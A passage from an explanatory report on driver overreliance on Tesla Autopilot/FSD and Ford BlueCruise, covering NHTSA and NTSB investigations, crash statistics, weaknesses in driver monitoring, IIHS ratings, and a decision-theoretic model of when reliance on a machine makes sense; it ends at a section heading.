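Four crashes cannot show how often drivers stop supervising Autopilot. NHTSA looked for patterns across hundreds of crashes in investigation EA22002. It opened the first stage in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot, and closed the investigation in April 2024.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes investigators' review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. For the 446 that happened between early 2018 and August 2022, they used onboard video, data logs and event data recorders, which save a car's speed, braking and steering just before a crash. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

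| What NHTSA concluded about the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little data | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
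| Set aside: the car was using FSD Beta, an earlier version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes in the top row killed 14 people. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The true number could be higher, because four of the crashes with too little data were also fatal. NHTSA's crash-by-crash list puts two Florida crashes from March and April 2019 in the top row, and their dates and car models match the Delray Beach and Key Largo crashes.

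### How long drivers had to react

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard was visible before impact. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in eight. With the reaction time and braking assumed for Delray Beach, a driver travelling at 70 mph would need to see a hazard about 3.7 seconds before impact to stop in time. An attentive driver could therefore probably have stopped in the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In many of the others, the driver could at least have slowed down or steered away, which is why NHTSA says an attentive driver had time to avoid or mitigate the frontal crashes.

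These times may be somewhat too long, because a driver can see a vehicle before it becomes a hazard. At Williston, the truck was in view before it began to turn.

NHTSA also examined what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either never braked or began braking less than a second before impact, and in 78% the same was true of steering. Hard braking for one second reduces a car's speed by only about 16 mph.

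The 82% figure describes how these crashes happened, not how common inattention is among people using Autopilot. A driver who looks up in time and brakes usually avoids the crash, so she never enters the data. NHTSA also did not give the same percentages for cars driven by hand, whose drivers sometimes hit things without braking too, so the figures don't show how much of the inattention Autopilot caused.

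Drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. NHTSA took this as evidence that the requirements did not keep them attentive.

The other two groups of crashes involved different mistakes. In one group, drivers accidentally switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel hard, but the cruise control kept the car moving. In the detailed analysis, 43 of 55 such cars crashed less than five seconds later. These drivers may have understood how well Autosteer worked but not known that it was off. In the low-traction crashes, cars generally left their lane almost as soon as they lost grip, so watching the road more closely might not have helped much. The more important decision was to keep using Autopilot in conditions where Tesla advised against it.

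### Weak checks on a system that invited confidence

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot encouraged drivers to rely on it but only weakly checked that they were paying attention. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving. Drivers tend to stop watching a system that rarely needs correcting, so Tesla needed stronger checks than the maker of a less capable system would.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" after testing Level 2 systems from other carmakers. When a driver tried to adjust Autopilot's steering by hand, the wheel resisted and then Autosteer switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. A Tesla driver who wanted to move slightly away from a lorry therefore had to turn Autosteer back on afterwards. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

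Comparing the designs supports the idea of a mismatch but does not show how many of the 467 crashes better checks would have prevented. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings. It conceded only that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances.

### Why the counts give no crash rate

NHTSA could not calculate a crash rate for Autopilot because it had no reliable figures for how many crashes happened with Autopilot on or how many miles people drove with it on.

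Tesla learns of crashes mainly through data that its cars send over the mobile network, so it may miss a crash that happens outside coverage or breaks the antenna. The data it receives is also mostly for crashes that set off airbags or other explosive restraints, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through this data. However, most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned had even less information, because they relied mainly on customers to report crashes. Tesla's count is therefore too low, but its share of the industry's counted crashes may still be higher than its true share.

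Many of the later reports came through a federal order that NHTSA issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* now requires carmakers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and either someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. A car at 70 mph travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the count can include drivers who switched the system off well before they crashed. NHTSA keeps the long window to allow for handovers and for drivers confused about whether the system is on.

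Carmakers do not have to report mileage under the order. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to record which level of automation was on just before impact. NHTSA declined to change the order for now. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) described the order as an early-warning system not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said NHTSA could request mileage when it investigated a particular defect.

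Even the crash reports that carmakers must file can be late or missing. Tesla did not report a fatal FSD crash from November 2023 until June 2024. While investigating FSD's performance in glare and other poor visibility, NHTSA learned that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

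### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla does have mileage data and has published safety figures since 2018. Its early quarterly reports gave only the average distance between crashes, but it now publishes more detail. It defines a major collision as one that deploys an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of the crash, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data* gives Tesla's North American results for the year to February 2026.

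| How people drove | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD (Supervised) | 5,300,676 |
| Tesla driven by hand with active safety features | 2,175,763 |
| Tesla driven by hand without active safety features | 855,132 |
| US average | 660,164 |

Teslas using FSD went eight times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, went 3.3 times as far as the average. FSD's advantage over those cars is therefore a factor of only 2.4. Some of Tesla's figures are also based on much less driving than others. Tesla counted 830 major collisions in cars using FSD and 250 in cars without active safety features, which covered about 214 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

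Tesla acknowledges that differences between its data and the government's may skew the US average up or down. It still calls FSD's safety benefit "clear and undeniable" and considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct evidence for it.

In a June letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected that Tesla had counted airbag deployments in its own cars but used federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many towed vehicles were in less severe crashes, so the mismatch makes the average driver look worse. Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag deployments instead. The objection applies only to the comparison with the US average, because Tesla uses its own definition of a major collision for all its cars.

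The comparison between Teslas has a different weakness, because people may use FSD more on safer roads. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, reports that Tesla's baseline is one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. Suppose FSD had no effect on safety, but highways made up 90% of FSD miles and only 30% of manual miles. At those rates, cars using FSD would go about 1.25 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 630,000 for cars driven manually. FSD would appear to make driving about twice as safe only because more of its miles were on highways.

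The difference in road use would have to be more extreme to produce the whole factor of 2.4, such as 95% of FSD miles and 15% of manual miles being on highways. Road type alone therefore probably does not explain Tesla's result. But drivers may also switch FSD off in bad weather, and the people and cars that use it may differ from those that do not.

Koopman also checked Tesla's baseline against federal data. In Tesla's figures, driving off the highway is about three times as dangerous as driving on it, while NHTSA reports fatality rates 1.92 times as high for rural driving as for urban driving. Koopman multiplies the two into a 5.7-fold discrepancy and says it could outweigh any advantage FSD has. But he is comparing airbag deployments with deaths, and highways with rural roads, so the 5.7 is not a valid correction to Tesla's figure. He has a stronger case when he says that Tesla has not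 published enough for outsiders to tell which roads it counts as highways.

Tesla reports a similar result for Europe, where cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres than manually driven Teslas with active safety features (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*). At the North American rate, drivers would have had only about 12 major collisions over that distance, so a few more or fewer would change the result considerably.

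Even a perfect comparison would measure only how safely the car and its supervising driver perform together. Drivers prevent some of the crashes FSD would otherwise have, and Tesla does not count those as collisions. A driver who concludes from Tesla's figures that FSD needs no supervision would be crediting the software for crashes that other drivers prevented, and would overtrust it.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

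On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, the driver told authorities that he had been using automation, but Tesla's head of AI disputed this. On 23 June, Condon (2026) described the car as "using an automated driving feature" when it hit the house. Readers could easily have concluded that the software had driven the car into the house.

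The NTSB published preliminary findings on 15 July. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, and it went straight through an intersection where drivers have to turn right.

Tesla had given much the same account four days after the crash and said the driver had kept the pedal down until impact, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and the pedal data do not show why he pressed the accelerator. He may have pressed it deliberately, mistaken it for the brake or lost consciousness.

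A crash like this belongs in the federal count if FSD was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver was controlling the speed. The count therefore includes some crashes that the software did not cause. A driver who overrides the software may still overtrust it. He may press the accelerator because he expects the car to keep steering or to stop for an obstacle. At Key Largo, McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, and he said he had expected the car to brake.

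### The fatal crashes since

Tesla had reported 17 fatal crashes involving its driver-assistance systems since June 2021 when Transport Topics published *Tesla Reports Another Fatality Involving Automated Driving*, about a crash that February. Reports have since increased sharply. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes in July 2026 alone, four of them fatal, compared with the previous record of 207 in May. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes found in federal filings.

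More Teslas now cover more miles with the systems on, so the increase does not show that the systems have become more dangerous. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* also points out that Tesla does not publish mileage data that outsiders can audit.

Other sources count different things. TeslaDeaths.com, a tracking site, lists at least 65 deaths in crashes involving Autopilot or FSD between 2013 and 2025, according to RTTNews. Fortune (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology in the past decade, and that more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. Many of the same crashes probably appear in more than one total, so the totals cannot be added together.

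Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Under the order, companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Tesla withholds all three on virtually every report. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Without these details, the public often cannot tell whether a driver was using Autopilot or FSD, or whether the system was designed for that road.

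Lambert has tried to identify the fatal crashes by matching the city, vehicle and time in Tesla's reports to local news stories. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed an oncoming driver. Police described a driver losing control, but Tesla's report lists the system's status as "Verified Engaged", according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026).

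Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reports the same status for a Tesla that crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, killing its driver. Police had suggested a medical emergency. As in Katy, the driver may have been pressing the accelerator, so the status does not show that the software set the speed.

In October 2025, other vehicles hit two Teslas from behind after the Teslas had stopped on highways in Florida and Arizona, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026). The cars may have braked for no reason, or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill. Even an attentive driver might have had little time to respond if the software braked needlessly, but a crash in which the driver fell asleep would raise the same question of overreliance as the earlier crashes.

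Independent researchers cannot sort the crashes as NHTSA did in EA22002, because Tesla withholds the crash descriptions from the public. NHTSA can read them, so it can still investigate. IIHS has asked the agency to stop companies from redacting entire descriptions. NHTSA says federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but it says it will keep reviewing whether it can publish more.

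## How cars check and enforce driver attention

In the crashes that NHTSA analysed, the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged. Cars cannot measure attention directly, but they can measure the force on the steering wheel, the direction of the driver's gaze and the car's position on a map. A driver engagement system uses these measurements to determine when to warn the driver, slow the car or withdraw the automation.

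### Steering torque

A torque sensor can detect that a driver is holding the wheel, but not whether she is looking at the road, so she can read a message with one hand on the wheel and never get a warning.

Carmakers allow some time without torque on the steering wheel before the first warning, since drivers don't steer constantly on a straight road. Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, allows 15 seconds when it requires hands on the wheel, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). A driver can reset the timer by tugging the wheel briefly and then let go again, much as Joshua Brown did for 37 minutes before the Williston crash.

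### Cameras that follow the head and eyes

BlueCruise also has a hands-free mode, which depends on a camera mounted on the steering column. The camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen or a footwell. The software counts her as attentive only when she is looking at the windshield. On the 2022 cars that the NTSB examined, it classified a driver as distracted after she had looked away for five continuous seconds.

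The weakness is the phrase "without a break", because a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could look at the central screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an hour without a warning. She would be watching the road 4% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 160 metres between glances.

A camera also cannot tell whether a driver facing the windshield is thinking about the road. Ford's camera was not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness feature measures variations in the driver's steering, so it is useless while the car steers itself.

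### Warnings and lockouts

If a BlueCruise driver looks away for too long, the car displays a message and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

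This sequence is useful when a driver has fallen asleep or become ill. It does much less when a driver answers the first warning every time and then goes back to her phone. IIHS followed 14 newcomers to partial automation in a Tesla Model 3, and they responded to the car's reminders but also learned to time brief responses to them. A driver who responds quickly has therefore noticed the warning but may not have gone back to supervising.

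A lockout is meant to discourage drivers from ignoring warnings. After a certain number of warnings, the car disables its automated steering for a while. But it counts only the inattention its sensors detect, so a driver who has learned to tug the wheel in time never comes close to a lockout.

### Limits on roads and speeds

Carmakers can also restrict where a system works. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise operates only in Blue Zones, which are mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. Such a limit would have prevented Autopilot from steering on the roads at Williston and Delray Beach, where trucks crossed in front of the cars. But this limit does not check the driver, and its effectiveness depends on how well the permitted roads match what the car can handle.

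Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving if the car was travelling above 65 mph. At long range, a sign or a bridge can register as a stopped car, and braking hard for a sign could cause a crash. Yet drivers could use hands-free BlueCruise at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph limit, so a driver who had read the whole manual could still expect the car to slow for a stopped vehicle.

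Drivers could also use the hands-required mode on any type of road, at speeds of up to 113 mph.

### The recall of two million Teslas

Tesla tried to strengthen its checks on drivers in December 2023 with recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. The software update added checks for drivers using Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approaching traffic controls, and eventually suspended drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to show they were supervising, according to Teslarati. Tesla still let Autosteer work outside those highways, although the NTSB had wanted Tesla to prevent that since the Williston crash.

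In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to the recall and opened another, RQ24009, into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in about four months after the update, none with recorded injuries. They were of the same three kinds as before: frontal collisions, loss of grip, and accidental cancelling of the automated steering. The update had therefore not eliminated any of these kinds, but the count does not show whether it reduced the crash rate, because NHTSA had no reliable mileage to compare the crashes with.

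NHTSA also tested cars with the recall update. When the cabin camera was obscured, it found no difference between the warnings before and after the update. The recall apparently did not help drivers who covered the camera, but the result doesn't show whether warnings improved for drivers the camera could see.

Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The drivers who most needed stricter checks may have been the least likely to choose them. NHTSA also questioned why Tesla had made other changes that seemed to address the same problems without including them in the recall.

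By the end of 2025, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is a high completion rate for a recall, partly because owners did not have to visit a garage. The rate does not measure how many drivers kept the optional part on or watched the road more closely. NHTSA is not known to have reached a decision in RQ24009.

### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

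Two crashes in early 2024 showed how camera-based driver monitoring can fail, although a camera that follows the eyes should be harder to trick than a torque sensor. Eight days apart, Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people in total. Both Ford drivers survived with minor injuries. The cars had recorded where the drivers were looking, which investigators of the Autopilot crashes could never establish.

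| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| Warnings to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last five seconds | Mostly on the central screen | On the windshield throughout |
| The software's classification of the driver | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
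| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

Both roads were Blue Zones, so limiting hands-free driving to approved highways prevented neither crash.

### San Antonio

The driver, a 44-year-old man, was on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane, possibly because its driver was impaired. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

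The Honda was in clear view for about 400 metres (1,300 feet), or nearly 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The warning eight seconds before impact meant that the Ford driver had already looked away for at least five seconds, so he seems to have missed the Honda entirely for the first four seconds it was in view. The warning still came early enough for him to stop, because the Honda was then about 270 metres away and he needed about 130 metres, given the reaction time and braking assumed for the earlier crashes.

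But the warning did not keep his eyes on the road. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. Each glance at the screen was well under the five-second limit, so the car did not warn him again.

Judging drivers only by how often they look up is a problem because each look must also last long enough for them to recognise a hazard. The San Antonio driver looked up at intervals of less than two seconds and still did not react. At night, the main sign that a car ahead has stopped is that it appears to grow larger, and someone who sees the road for a fifth of a second has little chance to notice this.

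He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen. He may have said this to protect himself, but he may also have believed it, since he had looked at the road several times and the car had stopped warning him.

The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The recorded glances are much better evidence of poor monitoring than the 7.7 seconds without torque at Delray Beach. They are weaker evidence that the automation caused the poor monitoring, because people also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. Ford's system recorded gaze only while BlueCruise was on, so investigators could not compare this driver's habits with and without it. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, which rules out unfamiliarity with the car.

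### Philadelphia

The second driver, a 23-year-old woman, was on Interstate 95 at 3:16 a.m. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her Ford hit the Elantra, and both men died.

The camera system recorded the driver as looking ahead for at least the last five seconds before impact. But a picture it took two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. Ford's software did not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object held in front of the road, so she could have read her phone without getting a warning.

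The phone evidence is inconclusive. Her call records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash and nothing later, but they would not show whether she was using an app. Investigators could not examine the phone itself.

Alcohol also makes it hard to tell how much the automation contributed. A hospital test three and a half hours after the crash measured the driver's blood alcohol at 0.126 grams per decilitre, and it was probably higher when she crashed. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A police sample, taken at an unrecorded time, measured 0.078 and also contained the active ingredient of cannabis. A drunk driver can look straight at a stopped car and fail to react, with or without a phone or automation, and the camera could not detect impairment.

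BlueCruise made it easier for her to keep driving in that state by holding the lane and speed. The NTSB listed impairment first in its probable cause, along with distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on and misuse of the system.

Her speed made the crash harder to avoid and more severe. An alert driver braking from 72.4 mph would need about 123 metres to stop, compared with about 59 metres from 45 mph, and the car had 2.6 times as much kinetic energy as it would have had at 45 mph. At that lower speed, Ford's cruise control would also have been allowed to slow for a stationary vehicle. In the crash, the combined camera and radar data identified a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale of five, and the automatic emergency brakes required a five.

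Ford offered a version of cruise control that followed speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to as much as 20 mph above the limit. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph because it did not include the roadworks. Even with the feature on, the car could therefore have allowed 75 mph if it had relied on the map, or 65 mph if its camera had read the signs.

An attentive, sober driver might have had difficulty too. Shortly before, another driver had swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers.

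### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new cars to add up short distractions over a longer period. Such a system would have kept count of the San Antonio driver's glances instead of starting again each time he looked up. The NTSB also asked Ford to make the system distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in front of it, and to time warnings to minimize how long drivers look away.

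Drivers could use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, and the NTSB wants Ford to prevent this. This did not cause either crash, because the braking was on in both cars. The NTSB also wants the speed-limit feature to be on during BlueCruise, with a smaller tolerance.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and repeated its request for technology that detects drunk drivers. NHTSA had already missed a statutory deadline for requiring such technology. The NTSB can only recommend these changes, and its recommendations to Ford cover only new cars.

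It also wants cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes and record what the automation was doing. Ford was receiving data from both cars about their drivers' gaze, but no data showing that the cars had crashed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

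Two years before these crashes, IIHS had announced a programme to rate such safeguards. IIHS (2022) said a good system would need to ensure that the driver's eyes were on the road and hands were either on the wheel or ready to grab it. It would also need escalating warnings and an emergency procedure for a driver who did not respond.

IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards nine days after the Philadelphia crash. It tested 14 systems and rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The acceptable system was Lexus's Teammate. GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were marginal, while BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD (then in beta) were among the poor, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper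 safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

A single rating combines several abilities, and a system that is good at one may be weak at another. Super Cruise was the only system to meet expectations in the test of what a car does when its driver stops responding altogether, but its overall rating was only marginal. That test measures how well a car protects a driver who has collapsed, so a good result doesn't show that the car will notice a driver who keeps glancing at a screen.

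IIHS also requires that the automation not engage when automatic emergency braking is off. Ford's BlueCruise did not meet this requirement, and the NTSB later recommended that Ford adopt a similar one.

The ratings are based on design and do not show that people crash less in cars with better ratings. Finding out would require mileage data that carmakers do not have to report. IIHS sees no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. It regards partial automation as a convenience that carries a risk, and safeguards as a way to limit that risk.

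### Whether FSD warns drivers that it cannot see

All these checks are meant to detect a driver who has stopped supervising. An attentive driver also needs to know when the car has become less capable, or she cannot adjust her trust. NHTSA's investigation EA26002 concerns whether Tesla's FSD warns drivers when this happens.

FSD relies entirely on cameras, and sun glare, fog or airborne dust can blind them. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. NHTSA first examined this software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The inquiry now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD in NHTSA*.

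By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning that late is little help, because the car may crash before the driver can start braking. The driver may have had no other sign of trouble, since FSD can keep steering smoothly after low sun stops its cameras from detecting the car in front. A driver squinting into the same sun may assume that the software sees better than she does.

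Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, had eliminated the problem with glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the change or which cars had it.

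The analysis was still under way on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, FSD recognising it and the driver getting a warning. It also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA excludes conditions that a car can clear by itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on.

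In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, divided into FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. NHTSA had declined to require such figures from every carmaker, but it could use Tesla's answer to calculate crash rates in this investigation.

NHTSA also raises the possibility that some drivers did not realise they were responsible for stepping in. An earlier warning would help a driver who knows she must take over but does not know that the cameras are blinded. It would be less help to a driver who expects the car to deal with poor visibility, so the warning's wording matters as well as its timing.

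### American practice and the United Nations rules

In the United States, no federal standard specifies how a Level 2 car must check its driver. Carmakers choose the sensors, time limits and penalties, and NHTSA can intervene if it finds a safety defect. The Autopilot recall resulted from such an intervention, and Tesla's update came more than two years after NHTSA opened its investigation.

A United Nations regulation covers driver control assistance systems, including those in Level 2 cars. In countries that apply it, a carmaker must show an approval authority that its system monitors whether the driver is engaged and warns the driver if not. The authority examines the system before customers can use it, as Dutch regulators did with Tesla's in 2026.

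The NTSB considers two sets of consumer tests, the European New Car Assessment Programme's protocols and the IIHS ratings, more stringent than anything the US government applies to driver monitoring.

Regulators who approve cars before sale can find a weakness before anyone is hurt, but only if they test for it. The BlueCruise camera would have passed a test in which the driver stares at her lap for ten seconds. A tester would have found the fault that mattered in San Antonio only by looking away repeatedly and glancing up for a fifth of a second each time.

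## When relying on a machine is the right decision

Whether a driver should rely on a car depends on how likely the car is to fail, how much harm a failure would do and what she gains by relying on it. Carmakers design driver engagement systems on the assumption that a driver should not look away from the road for long. A driver who has looked away a thousand times without trouble may disagree, but her record alone doesn't show that the assumption is wrong.

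### The reliance threshold

Let f be the probability that a machine fails on a given occasion. Let b be the benefit of relying on it when it succeeds and L the loss when it fails, both measured against not relying on it. The expected net benefit of relying on it is (1 − f)b − fL, which is positive only if f is below b/(b + L). If the benefit and the loss are equal, this threshold is one half, and it falls towards zero as the loss grows. A person overrelies on the machine if she relies on it when the true f is above the threshold.

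In an invented example, a driver wants to glance at a message while her car steers itself. Reading the message gains her 1 unit, and a crash that she would have prevented by watching loses her 10,000. Looking away makes sense only if such crashes happen in fewer than 1 in 10,001 glances, but they happen in 1 in 5,000, about twice that rate. She therefore loses about one unit per glance on average, even though 99.98% of glances end well.

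Her own experience will probably mislead her. After 1,000 such glances, about 82% of drivers will have seen no failure (0.9998^1,000 ≈ 0.82), and each of them will have gained 1,000 units and lost nothing. If drivers judge the car by their own records, most will conclude that looking away is safe.

A driver who thinks the car fails only once in 20,000 glances will expect to gain about half a unit each time she looks away, so her overtrust makes her overrely on the car. If she put the rate at 1 in 8,000, she would still be overtrusting the car, but she would not look away, because that rate is above the threshold. She could also overrely on the car without overtrusting it. If she knows the true failure rate but wrongly believes that a failure would only dent the bumper, a loss of 1,000 units, she will think the threshold is 1 in 1,001 and look away.

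In the early 1980s, the sociologist Coleman's *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* compared placing trust in someone to placing a bet. A rational, risk-neutral person should place trust if the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing is greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Rearranging this condition gives the same threshold. Coleman's "placing trust" is an action, so it corresponds to reliance here.

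In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephones a London bank on a Friday afternoon and asks for £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard will not release his ship without it. The manager arranges the payment in minutes, with no contract. He knows exactly what the bank could lose, but has only a rough idea of what the shipowner's future business is worth. If that business were worth £5,000, the loan would make sense only if the chance of default was below 2.4%.

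Coleman noted that the probability is often the least well known of the three quantities. People therefore look for information that will move their estimate well away from the threshold, in either direction. A bank can ask about a shipowner's history, but a driver may have little information beyond her own trips.

### Whether a situation calls for trust

The threshold applies only if relying on the machine puts something at risk. Wagner and Arkin (2011) devised a test for this, so that a robot could recognise when it had to trust a person or when a person was trusting it. Their example is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and another catches them. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the person leaning back.

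| | Partner catches | Partner does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Lean back | 6 | −6 |
| Stay upright | 0 | 0 |

The situation calls for trust if it meets four conditions. The partner must not act first, or the person would already know the result. The payoff from leaning back must depend on what the partner does, and here it varies by 12 units. The payoff from staying upright must not depend on the partner. Finally, being caught must be better than staying upright, which must be better than being dropped.

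The person trusts her partner only if she also believes that he is sufficiently likely to catch her, and then leans back. The reliance threshold gives a figure for "sufficiently likely", which Wagner and Arkin leave unspecified. Because the benefit and the loss are both 6, leaning back makes sense if the chance of being dropped is less than half. In the driver's table, the payoffs are 1 or −10,000 for looking away and 0 for watching the road, so by the same calculation she would have to be more than 99.99% confident in the car to look away.

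Some situations fail the test because the person has nothing to lose, as when a volunteer in the staged fire believed the smoke was fake. In one of Wagner and Arkin's examples, the trusting choice has a payoff of 13 or 6, and the other choice has a payoff of 6 either way. Other situations fail because both choices leave the person dependent on someone else, which Wagner and Arkin call "forced trust". A passenger in a moving driverless taxi is in roughly that position.

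In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), Wagner, Robinette and Howard later tested whether ordinary people agreed with the conditions. They had 128 people read short stories about investing money, finding a way through a building or hiring someone, and say whether the character's decision at the end showed trust. The readers' answers matched the conditions 93% of the time for situations that called for trust, but only 66% of the time for those that did not. The lower figure may reflect some readers using the word "trust" for any confidence in another person, even with nothing at stake.

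### Relying too often and relying at the wrong times

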